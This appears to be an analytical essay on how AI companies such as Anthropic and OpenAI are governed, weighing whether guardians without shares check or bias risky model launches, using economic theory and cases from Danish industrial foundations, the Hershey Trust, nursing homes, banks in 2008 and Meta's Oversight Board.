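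The Federal Reserve is an imperfect model of public accountability. Presidents of its regional banks cast five of the twelve votes on interest rates, and no elected official appoints them. But the Board of Governors, whose members the U.S. president appoints, must approve them, and Congress could abolish the arrangement. Voters can therefore hold even these officials to account indirectly, though it might take several elections.

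The central bank has also become more open without losing its independence. In 2011, Bernanke introduced regular press conferences after its interest-rate meetings. Guardians could explain in public why they had approved a risky release while still keeping commercial secrets, so they do not have to stay silent to remain independent.

### The objection to founder control

Anthropic's listing drew attention to another unelected group, its founders. The first draft of the prospectus had no founder share, according to Legal 500. The Trust held control in that draft, and a later draft added the single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote.

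Critics object that this kind of share protects founders from investors. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many American pension funds, has long asked companies that go public with unequal voting rights to return to one vote per share within seven years. Anthropic's founder share has no fixed end date.

Shareholders of other companies have sued over founder control. Legal 500 describes Delaware lawsuits over arrangements that would entrench the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and over a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Both companies had sold shares to the public before they proposed the change. Anthropic put the founder share in place before its first public sale and described it on the prospectus's cover, so buyers will find it harder to complain that they lost a vote they had paid for.

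The critics have a good case that seven people should not hold this much power indefinitely, but their remedy would move it to other investors. If Anthropic cancelled the Class F share, Class A shareholders would elect three directors, and the founders would still have about 22% of those votes. If it also abolished the Trust, the same shareholders would probably elect the whole board. Hospital patients whose lives depended on a safe model would have no vote unless they owned stock, and a million votes would cost $83 million at the offer price.

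Weakening the Trust could leave the public worse off. The trustees do not represent the public, but they have a duty to consider its interests, while Class A shareholders can vote for whatever raises their share price. Anyone who objects to the founders because nobody elected them has the same reason to object to shareholder control.

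## Does removing the financial stake remove a useful check or a harmful bias?

Shareholders have no better claim than trustees to speak for the public, but they lose money when their company makes a mistake. Many economists think this makes them careful. Others reply that owners are careful only with their own money, and that an AI accident could cost other people far more than the company is worth.

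### What a stake is good for

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that the owners of large companies had lost control of them. FEE, an American free-market foundation, explains that the average shareholder owns too little to make watching the managers worthwhile, so the managers can pursue their own goals at the expense of profit.

Henry Manne, a law professor, replied in 1965 that takeovers would keep managers in check. His article, *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (reprinted as Manne, 2009), described a market in which people compete for control of companies. Suppose a company's shares trade at $60 because its managers waste money, but would be worth $100 under better ones. A bidder can offer the shareholders $80, replace the board and make $20 a share. Managers waste less when they fear such a takeover, so even the smallest shareholder benefits.

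The argument holds only if a company's share price closely follows how well its managers run it, and if takeovers work. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research on mergers and concludes that the market for hostile takeovers produces "no meaningful benefits at all." In any case, nobody can take over Anthropic or OpenAI against the wishes of the people who now control them.

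*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) treats takeovers as only one form of discipline. It examines how organisations survive when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the gains and losses. The paper divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. The owner of a small shop can do all four because she bears the losses from her own mistakes. In an organisation where the decision-makers do not bear those losses, the people who propose and carry out a plan should not also approve and check it.

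Fama and Jensen therefore do not conclude that every director must own shares. They point out that such a rule would make a company choose directors for their wealth as well as their skill, and that people with most of their money in one company tend to avoid risks worth taking. But they still expect something to discipline the board, and they find that what does so differs between kinds of organisation.

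| Organisation | Who gains or loses money | What disciplines the board |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Shareholders | The share price and the threat of a takeover |
| Large law or accounting firm | The partners | Partners see the effects of decisions and elect the managing board |
| Mutual fund | The customers | Customers can withdraw their money |
| Nonprofit | Nobody owns the surplus | Board members usually give their own money or time |

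Anthropic and OpenAI partly follow the rule about separating the steps, since executives propose a launch and other people can refuse it. But they lack most of the discipline in the table. Investors can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their money from the company, and neither company is known to require its guardians to donate. Fama and Jensen also expect a nonprofit's board to have few or no inside voting members, because no bidder can remove a board that colludes with management. Altman had a vote on the OpenAI Foundation's board. No executives are trustees of Anthropic's Trust, but the company pays its trustees, while the nonprofit directors in Fama and Jensen's account usually serve without pay.

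Guardians who answer to no owners may also tolerate waste. *Agents Without Principals*, a law review article on nonprofits and commercial firms, argues that an organisation without shareholders can become so inefficient that the waste costs more than the profits shareholders would have taken. A director without shares would lose no money if Anthropic built an unneeded $20 billion data centre, and might ask fewer questions before approving it.

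### What a stake leaves out

Owners have a similar problem with harm to outsiders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person who cannot pay for all the harm he might cause will take too many risks. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he loses everything either way. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant even if it is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on safety.

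Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets cover the possible harm have the right incentives on both points. Insurance could give people with fewer assets the same incentives, but they have little reason to buy it. If a company worth $1.5 trillion insured itself against an accident costing $10 trillion, 85% of the premium would cover damage the company could not have paid for anyway. Insurance may even make matters worse if the insurer cannot see how carefully the company behaves, since the company would no longer bear the loss.

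Courts can strengthen the incentive by making a company pay only if it was negligent. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can run a $5 billion test that cuts the chance of a ruinous accident from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the company has to pay after any accident, the test reduces its expected loss from $7.5 billion to $3 billion. That saves $4.5 billion, which is less than the test costs, so the company skips it. If running the test frees the company from liability, it saves the full $7.5 billion, so the company runs it. But a court would first have to decide which tests a careful AI company should run, and the company would have to believe the court would enforce that standard.

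*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes an exception to Shavell's result, in which a company that cannot pay for an accident may take too much care, provided the care makes the accident less likely rather than merely smaller. One reason is that a company bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so the spending costs its owners slightly less than it seems to. This discount is tiny when an accident is unlikely, so the exception matters little for rare catastrophes.

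Shares can also distort a director's attention. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity and clear writing. One teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer can do better by paying a fixed wage, even when good measures of some tasks exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

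A director who owns shares can check their price every day but has no similar measure of danger. She may therefore study sales forecasts more closely than safety tests, without ever deciding to neglect safety. Paying her a fixed fee instead of shares removes that distraction but does not ensure that she reads the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. Anthropic has done something similar, since its founders and staff own shares and its trustees do not. The arrangement helps only if the people responsible for safety can stop the people responsible for sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the employer wants both kinds of work done well, but shareholders may not want to pay for safety that mostly protects other people.

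A further argument for removing the stake comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who proposed in 1980 that nonprofits arise where buyers cannot judge the quality of what they pay for. For example, a family choosing a nursing home for a parent with dementia cannot see what happens there at night. The owners of a commercial home could profit by cutting the night staff. A nonprofit cannot pay its surplus to anyone, so its managers have less reason to cheat.

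AI models are also hard to judge, but Hansmann's argument fits them imperfectly. The buyers he describes choose the product, whereas a patient in a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company. Anthropic and OpenAI Group can also pay profits to their investors. Only the guardians must have no financial stake, while many of the people who build and test the models own shares.

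*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the argument even for ordinary nonprofits. A manager who cannot keep the profits from cheating buyers can still gain leisure by doing poor work. Cheats can also set up nonprofits, so buyers cannot rely on the legal form to know whom to trust. An Anthropic trustee could similarly save time by approving a long Risk Report without reading it. Since management usually writes the proposals, a lazy trustee is more likely to let a dangerous launch through than to stop a safe one.

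### A launch worth $15 billion

The earlier example of a three-month delay assumed that everyone knew the odds. But a board's mistakes about the odds matter as much as its incentives, and a slightly more general calculation can include both.

Suppose that delaying a launch costs the company's owners *c*, that releasing the model now has a probability *q* of causing harm *H*, and that the company is worth *V*. The owners cannot lose more than the company, so their expected loss from an accident is *q* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. They gain from releasing now if *c* is larger than this expected loss, but society gains only if *c* is larger than *q* × *H*.

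Let *c*, the cost of the delay, be $15 billion, a little less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and let *V* be $1.5 trillion, the company's value at the share sale. The other two numbers, a 0.5% chance of an accident and $10 trillion of harm if one happens, are invented. The owners' expected loss from releasing the model is $7.5 billion, half the cost of the delay, so they release it. But the company should wait, because the expected harm to society is $50 billion, more than three times that cost.

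A director with 0.001% of the company has $15 million in shares and gains $75,000, on average, from the release. A founder with $20 billion in shares gains about $100 million. Barring trustees from owning shares removes only a small temptation compared with the founders'.

With these figures, the owners would want to delay only if the chance of an accident were above 1%, while society would want to delay at anything above 0.15%. Between those two points, a director who owns shares has a financial incentive to make the wrong decision. The gap exists because the possible harm exceeds the company's value. If the worst accident would cost $1 trillion and the law made the company pay for all of it, the owners and society would agree about every launch. In practice, victims have to prove that the model caused their losses, so owners may also neglect harm that the company could afford to pay for.

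Now suppose that the true chance of an accident is only 0.05%. The expected harm is then $5 billion, so the company should release the model. If directors who own no shares overestimate the risk tenfold, they will still put it at 0.5% and block the launch. Their mistake costs society a net $10 billion, and they bear none of that loss. A director with 0.001% of the shares would be more than $140,000 worse off and would have good reason to question the 0.5% estimate.

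But her shares would not make her a better judge of the danger. She profits from the release whether the true figure is 0.05% or 0.5%, so she has no financial reason to find out which. The shares give her a reason to challenge an estimate that is blocking a launch, but not one that is too low. She would be right to vote for the release in this case, but she would have voted the same way if the danger had been ten times as great.

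She would be more useful in preventing waste. If the tests finished without finding a problem and nobody got round to lifting the delay, each further week would cost her about $11,500. A stake corrects errors about the company's own money, including pointless delays, but it worsens neglect of harm to other people.

Which error costs more in total depends on how often each occurs. In the example, wrongly releasing the dangerous model costs society an expected $35 billion, and wrongly delaying the safer one costs $10 billion. A board without shares therefore does better than the owners if it blocks fewer than three and a half safer launches for each dangerous one it stops. A nervous board could easily exceed that ratio, because most launches are probably safe.

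The calculation also treats the owners' loss from a delay as society's loss, but the two are rarely equal. If customers buy a similar model from a competitor in the meantime, most of the $15 billion goes to somebody else, and society loses less than the owners do. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment, the delay also harms patients, and the company's accounts don't include that harm. A board that counts only the harm from releasing a model therefore neglects people outside the company too.

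### Reputation, belief and status

People without shares still have other motives. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, argues that removing the profit motive lets an organisation serve those motives directly, by adopting a mission. But they can also lead a board to make bad decisions.

Fama and Jensen's argument relies heavily on reputation. Most outside directors of large companies have important jobs elsewhere, and a board seat lets them show they are good at overseeing managers. The fee matters less to them than the damage to their careers if the company fails so badly that somebody takes it over. Eminent guardians probably think the same way. A former chair of the Federal Reserve would surely rather lose $75,000 than be known for approving a disaster. For somebody like that, a small shareholding might matter little, either as a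 check or as a bias.

But reputation depends on what other people notice. If a new model helped criminals shut down a city's hospitals, newspapers would name everyone who had approved it. Probably nobody would connect a treatment arriving three months late with a delay in releasing a model. Fear of blame can therefore make a board too cautious about sudden, obvious accidents and not cautious enough about dangers that will appear only after its members have left. A director who wants another board seat also has a reason to avoid becoming known for quarrelling with chief executives.

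Belief in the mission can make people work hard without reward. Fama and Jensen think that donors trust a nonprofit's board more when its members give their own money or time. They also describe how the Catholic Church secures its priests' loyalty by training them mostly in skills of little use elsewhere and promising them a living for life, so their interests depend on its survival. A trustee who had spent her whole career in AI safety might be similarly tied to that field, and might find it hard to tell friends who feared a model that it was harmless.

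Mistaken beliefs can also last a long time, because guardians get little feedback. A manager who misjudges what customers want soon sees sales fall, but a guardian who overestimates the danger of AI may see nothing happen for years and conclude that her caution worked. Fried and Reiter's warning that guardians may do too much applies best to those who have strong convictions and no regular evidence that could prove them wrong.

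Status can give a trustee an interest in the company's growth, much as shares would. A seat at one of the world's most valuable companies brings access to ministers and invitations to speak, and it brings more of them as the company grows. Forbidding trustees to own shares does not stop them from enjoying this status. A trustee who also wants her colleagues to renew her term each year may avoid becoming the one who always objects.

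### The pressures that remain

Anthropic and OpenAI have to compete whether or not their guardians own shares. Business customers notice when a model is slow, expensive or unreliable, and many can switch. This limits the kind of waste that *Agents Without Principals* describes, even without a takeover threat. Customers are much less likely to leave over a small chance of a catastrophe, because they cannot measure it and most of the harm would fall on other people.

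Anthropic also has a daily share price now, which its trustees can read without owning shares. They can respond to a sudden fall by asking management what went wrong, without the pressure to approve the next launch that a director worried about her own savings might feel.

Lenders usually prefer steadier companies than shareholders do. A bank that lends at 6% earns the same interest if the company triples in value, but can lose its money if the company fails. Suppliers that are owed money are in the same position, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out. But a lender mainly cares about repayment, which a long safety delay can threaten as much as an accident can.

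Staff can push in either direction. OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back, but a company that ignores safety can also lose researchers who care about it, as OpenAI lost Leike. A board whose members own no shares still has to keep enough staff to run the company and test its models.

Rivals change the calculation most. Suppose there is an 80% chance that, if Anthropic delays the dangerous model in the first example, a less careful company will release an equally dangerous one anyway. The delay then prevents only $10 billion of the $50 billion in expected harm, which no longer justifies the $15 billion it costs. If two companies reason this way about each other, both may release their models even though both boards would rather wait. Taking away the directors' shares does not solve this problem, because it does not change what the other company will do.

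The board may still benefit from questioning the 80% estimate, which would probably come from managers who own shares and gain if the board accepts a high figure. If the true chance were 60%, the delay would prevent $20 billion of expected harm and the company should wait.

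## What does the record of comparable organisations show?

People with no personal stake have controlled large businesses for more than a century, so researchers can test some of this theory. They have done so most thoroughly in Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

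### Danish companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. Usually the founder gave it his shares late in life so that the company would outlive him. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, describe how little a foundation's directors are influenced by money or outside pressure. The directors typically choose their own successors and hold no shares or options in the company. They earn about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed Danish companies receive. Their average age is 64, so few can hope the seat will lead to a better job. A state regulator can replace them for gross violations of the law, but not for running the company badly.

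Companies controlled by people with no financial stake mostly earn no less than others, which suggests that such people do not neglect costs. *Foundation ownership and financial performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2002) found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen were at least as efficient as other companies listed there. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013), an early draft, compared Nordic foundation-owned companies with investor-owned ones, some of them matched by size and industry. The foundation-owned companies made similar profits, took less risk and grew more slowly. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2026) compared listed companies around the world and found much the same on profits.

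The Danish comparison may make the foundations look better than they are. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable investor-owned firms, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the data, while foundations generally refuse to sell. A foundation that is short of capital may also invest only in its best projects, which raises its average return but leaves other good projects undone. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their peers, while larger ones tend to do better.

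The survival figures look more impressive. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others.

| | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of surviving past 40 years** | 30% | 10% |
| **Share of those alive at age 30 that are gone by 60** | 30% | 80% |
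| **Owners' capital as a share of assets** | 52% | 42% |

Much of this gap probably has other causes. A founder tends to hand over his company when it is about 30 years old and doing well, so businesses that failed early never came under foundation ownership. The study also counts a company as gone if another company absorbs it. Foundations rarely sell, so their companies would last longer by this measure even if the foundations ran them no better. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to disappear than family firms were. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that cautious founders may choose foundations, rather than foundations making companies cautious.

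Foundations with an interest in the research also helped to pay for it. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, had part-funded the project, a fact missing from the original article. The researchers stated that the grants guaranteed their freedom and that nobody interfered. Lenders, who have their own money at risk, seem to agree that foundation-owned companies are safer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) reports that banks charge these companies lower interest and attach fewer conditions to their loans.

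In ordinary years, managers of foundation-owned companies were less likely to leave than managers elsewhere, after adjusting for the number of managers and the size of the company. After a loss-making year, they were slightly more likely to leave. The data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations, and among large companies the extra rise in departures after losses was too small to rule out chance. Still, there is no sign that these boards, whose directors hold no shares, fail to act when a company loses money.

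### Separate boards

To find out why some foundations do better than others, Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 of them and the companies they control. They thought a foundation's directors would judge a company more objectively if they did not also run it. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while those that shared three or more earned 3.8%.

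That gap is too large for board membership alone to explain, as Hansmann and Thomsen themselves say. A profitable company can more easily afford a second set of directors, so high profits may lead to separate boards as well as result from them. Hansmann and Thomsen used older records to test which came first. A score for how separate each foundation was from its company in 1998 predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later, which supports their explanation. But the relationship vanished when they looked only at changes within each company, although few foundations changed enough in those years for that test to find much.

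The OpenAI Foundation falls into the less profitable group, because even with the two separate directors it has promised, a board of eight could have six shared ones. None of Anthropic's trustees sits on the company's board. The Danish companies did best when one or two people sat on both boards, and those with no overlap earned less than average. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a shared director keeps the foundation informed. Only 7% of the companies had no overlap, so this is only weak evidence against complete separation, but it fits the worry that Anthropic's trustees depend on management for what they know.

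Denmark's savings banks had the opposite arrangement. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become companies controlled by foundations, and required most of a foundation's directors to come from the bank's own board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics put part of the blame on poor supervision by the foundations. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2011. The banks also differed from Carlsberg because no admired founder had entrusted them to anyone. Hansmann and Thomsen think foundation directors work hard without financial reward partly because they see themselves as the founder's heirs.

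This explanation limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from the Danish record. A typical Danish foundation's first duty is to keep the founder's company alive and successful, so a director who is loyal to the mission wants profits. People who guard the mission at an AI company may have to make decisions that cost it money. The Danish studies are therefore good evidence against the objection that people without shares will let a business decay, but they hardly test whether such people can restrain one.

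The foundations also have money at stake. Hansmann and Thomsen expected those with a broad charitable purpose to press hardest for profit, because they can give away whatever the company earns, but breadth of purpose had no significant effect on its own. The OpenAI Foundation's large shareholding makes it more like these foundations than Anthropic's Trust is. The Danish companies usually pay for growth out of earnings, but neither AI company does.

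These studies also would not show whether a board is good at preventing a rare disaster. Suppose boards of this kind fail to prevent one disaster every 10,000 company-years on average. Following 394 companies for ten years gives at most 3,940 company-years, so there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no disaster. Beer and hearing aids could not cause a disaster on the scale people fear from AI, and governments already decide whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell.

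### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation shows that such a body can act forcefully. It owns just over a quarter of the shares in Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but has about three-quarters of the votes. By 2025 the company was losing ground to its rival Eli Lilly and had replaced its chief executive. The board then proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping continuity, but according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*, the foundation wanted a more extensive change.

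The two sides could not agree. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, would leave, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the board would go. Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates for chair and vice-chair the same day. At the shareholder meeting on 14 November, seven directors stepped down and Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, became chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

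Four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in 2023, and three of the four lost their seats within days. The Danish foundation replaced seven board members in 24 days and kept control. Its votes alone don't explain the difference, because OpenAI's directors also had complete formal control. The foundation also explained what it wanted, had successors ready and left the new chief executive in place. Most importantly, it wanted a faster commercial recovery, which gave investors and staff little reason to unite against it. The case would be a much better precedent for AI if the foundation had replaced the board to delay a profitable drug.

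The outcome also brought the two bodies closer together. Sørensen already chaired the foundation, and BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma’s Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* notes that he would now chair the company's board too. Holding both posts lets him act quickly, but it also means he supervises himself. If the company's recovery fails, the foundation will have to decide whether its own chair is to blame.

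### The Hershey Trust

American tax law has discouraged industrial foundations since 1969, but one well-known example survived. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust that supports a school for poor children. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the controlling stake and spread the school's money over other investments. Many people in the company's home town feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees abandoned the plan.

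Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used the share price to estimate what this cost. The price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale, then fell to $65 when the trustees abandoned it. After allowing for movements in the wider market, they found a gain of over 25% and then a loss of nearly 12%, according to Harvard Law School's *When sweet charity became bittersweet*. They concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They put the trust's loss at about $850 million, which is roughly its part of the total, since it owned a little under a third of the shares. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, mistakenly describes the whole $2.7 billion as the school's loss.

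The estimate shows that buyers would have paid much more for Hershey than its stock market value under the trust's control. It doesn't show that the trustees were running the company badly, because a rival might pay extra to merge two sales forces or close a factory. The share price also doesn't reflect the harm a closure would do to the town. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study rests on one event at one company, and that Hershey had outperformed the Dow Jones index and its industry for decades. But that performance is weak evidence against the estimate, because a company can do well under one owner and still be worth more under another.

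The attorney general's actions are the more useful part of the story for AI companies. The trustees owed their duty to the children, and diversifying the trust's investments would have made the school's income safer. The attorney general argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", a claim that Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls novel and strongly criticises. Unlike most of the shareholders who stood to gain, the workers who stood to lose their jobs were voters in his state.

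OpenAI depends on officials of the same kind to enforce its mission. These elected officials can force powerful trustees to back down, but they may do it for their voters rather than for the mission. OpenAI's promise to remain in California, for example, protects Californian jobs more obviously than it protects humanity.

At other times supervision at Hershey has been weak. The school's former pupils challenged the trustees in court and lost because they had no legal right to sue. The judges praised their concern but said that Milton Hershey had never intended a "shadow board" of graduates. That left the attorney general as almost the only outsider who could hold the trustees to account.

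Later complaints concerned the trustees' own conduct. The trust had bought a struggling golf course for about $12 million, and critics claimed that it had paid far too much and helped local investors. Some trustees also sat on the chocolate company's board and collected fees from both. The attorney general's office investigated, found no breach of duty, and in 2013 secured new rules on conflicts of interest and pay. Further disputes led to a second agreement in 2016, under which several trustees left and the rest accepted a ten-year limit on service.

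Trustees who cannot own the profits may still enjoy the fees and socialising with local business people. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, so they are not also paid as directors, but the company does pay them for their time. Hershey's experience suggests that those payments need as much scrutiny as any shareholding.

### Nursing homes and hospitals

American health care includes organisations with and without owners that do the same work, so their results can be compared. Hansmann's theory predicts that nonprofits will give better care where patients cannot judge its quality. But a simple comparison could mislead, because healthier patients may be more likely to choose nonprofit nursing homes.

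*Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski and colleagues, 2013) uses distance to separate the effect of ownership from differences between patients. Patients leaving hospital often go to a nursing home nearby, so some end up in a nonprofit home mainly because they live close to one. Those patients were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and recovered more of their mobility, than similar patients who lived nearer a for-profit home. The method assumes that living near a nonprofit home has no other connection with a patient's health.

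Private equity firms have stronger financial incentives than ordinary for-profit owners, because they buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell them within a few years. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, also used distance, and found that going to a nursing home owned by such a firm raised a short-stay patient's risk of dying within 90 days by about a tenth. The homes employed fewer nurses after the purchase. But most of the homes were already for-profit, so the study compares strong financial incentives with ordinary ones and doesn't show what would have happened under a nonprofit.

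The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 at the others, while death rates among Medicare patients changed by about the same amount in both groups. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that deaths rose in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, and that the effect then shrank. Hospitals in financial trouble are more likely to convert, which makes both results hard to interpret.

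The care studies are more relevant to AI than the Danish ones because they measure harm as well as profit. They suggest that owners who want money quickly can endanger people who cannot see what is happening to them, but that ordinary for-profit ownership is sometimes harmless. However, a nonprofit nursing home removes the profit motive from the whole organisation, while Anthropic and OpenAI have removed it from at most a few people at the top. They look more like a for-profit home with an independent committee above it, an arrangement the care studies did not examine.

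### Directors who own shares

Research on ordinary companies gives the best evidence for the opposing view, that directors should have money at risk. *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (Bhagat, Carey and Elson, 1999) found that when a large American company performed badly, its board was more likely to replace the chief executive if the outside directors owned more of its shares. The study measured these holdings in dollars, because a tiny percentage of a large company can be a good part of a director's savings. *Corporate Governance and Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2008) found the same pattern and also linked directors' shareholdings to higher operating profits in later years.

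Directors partly choose how many shares to hold, so it is hard to separate cause from effect. Someone who expects a company to do well may buy more of its shares, and an assertive person may both insist on a large holding and be more willing to dismiss people. The Danish boards give another reason to doubt that shareholding is the cause, since managers there also left more often after losses even though the foundation's directors owned no shares.

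These studies also define failure in financial terms. A board with large shareholdings may dismiss a chief executive quickly when profits fall, but OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman when the company was worth more than ever, saying they could not trust him. Directors with shares would have had a strong financial reason to overlook such distrust.

Owners who plan to give their money away may behave differently again. White (2013), in the working paper *Greed is Good*, examined listed companies whose large shareholders had pledged money to charity. White found that the pledges caused managers to serve shareholders less well, and that this outweighed any benefit. Earlier experiments had suggested that people work more honestly for an employer who gives his profits away. A shareholder who will not keep the money may watch the company's spending less closely. If that is right, the pledges of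 Anthropic's founders could weaken financial discipline at the company, although each founder would still have billions of dollars left.

### Banks in 2008

Large banks resemble AI companies in that outsiders bear much of the damage when one fails. If serving shareholders' interests were enough to keep a company safe, the banks whose boards did this best should have fared better than others in the financial crisis.

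Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, judged by standard ratings of matters such as the directors' independence, had lower returns. Investors had rewarded many of the hardest-hit banks in the years before the crisis. One explanation is that these boards took the risks that shareholders wanted and the risks turned out badly.

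The measure of a good board did not depend mainly on how many shares its directors owned, so the result is not direct evidence against directors owning shares. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examines share ownership more directly, though among chief executives. Banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price did no better in the crisis, and may have done worse. Most of the executives kept their shares and lost large sums, which suggests that they had not seen the danger.

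This weakens the hope that a personal stake makes people notice a catastrophe in advance, since a chief executive who loses a fortune in an accident he did not expect had the right incentive to avoid it and still failed. It also weakens the simplest argument against a personal stake, which is that bankers knowingly gambled with other people's money.

Some of Denmark's savings banks also took excessive risks in the same years, even though the foundations behind them had no shareholders to please. In Beltratti and Stulz's sample, the large banks that did better had relied more on customers' deposits and entered the crisis with more capital, which absorbed losses whether or not their directors had foreseen them.

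## What changes would make such a body more trustworthy?

Most proposals for reforming the bodies that oversee AI companies try to make it more likely that a few trustees or directors will notice a danger, object to it and get their way. Such reforms depend more on people than bank capital does. In 2008, capital protected some banks even though their directors had not foreseen the crisis.

### Publishing the rules and the reasons

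The easiest reform is to publish the agreements that govern the body, as loops asked Anthropic to do before its listing. Bilanz also describes the Trust as opaque. Publication might help an opponent find a loophole, but Anthropic's managers, who are best placed to use one, already know the terms.

Publishing the guardians' votes and reasons would be a riskier change. A record of disagreements would show whether the guardians ever oppose management, which outsiders cannot see now. But if everyone knows which guardian cast the deciding vote, founders and politicians know whom to pressure. A full account of why a model is dangerous could also help somebody misuse it. The guardians could publish the vote count immediately and their reasons six months later, without the technical details.

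Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a promised annual series, closes with a commentary from the Trust that fills at most two pages. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith." A yearly commentary would be a good place for trustees to state how often they met and which of their recommendations the company rejected. The rest of the report is the company's assessment of itself, so trustees might write more freely in a document of their own.

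### Staff and a budget

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say in *How to design an AI ethics board* that part-time directors who rely on management for information need an ally inside the company who does not report to management. Internal auditors could do this job, and so could an ethics board, which usually advises the directors and cannot give orders.

Schuett and colleagues describe what such a board might do. It could hire outside auditors, or a "red team" of specialists who try to break a model's safeguards. It could check whether the company's risk procedures work in practice. It could also hear from an engineer whose boss has threatened to fire her for mentioning a serious flaw she found. Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could do all of this with its own staff, and would then rely less on management's summaries.

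Twenty evaluators at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, which Anthropic earned in under three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Duplicated work and slower decisions are bigger drawbacks than the expense. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes Fried's complaint that needing the Trust's agreement can already "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Schuett and colleagues add that the company's own teams may test less thoroughly if they expect somebody else to check. They also think a badly run whistleblower channel could easily make things worse.

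If the guardians can only advise, the most forceful thing they can do is resign publicly. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time. But board members can resign only once, and the company chooses what replaces the board. Axon's next ethics council advised on a limited number of products.

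### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further in separating a body of outsiders from its managers. Since January 2021, its Oversight Board has ruled on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta funds the board several years ahead through a purpose trust, which started with $130 million. The trust funds a separate company that hires and pays the board's members. A manager who dislikes a ruling therefore cannot stop their pay, although Meta appointed the trustees.

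The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on general policy does not. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, so Facebook set a term of two years. Meta still writes those rules, and when it announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, the board had no power to stop it.

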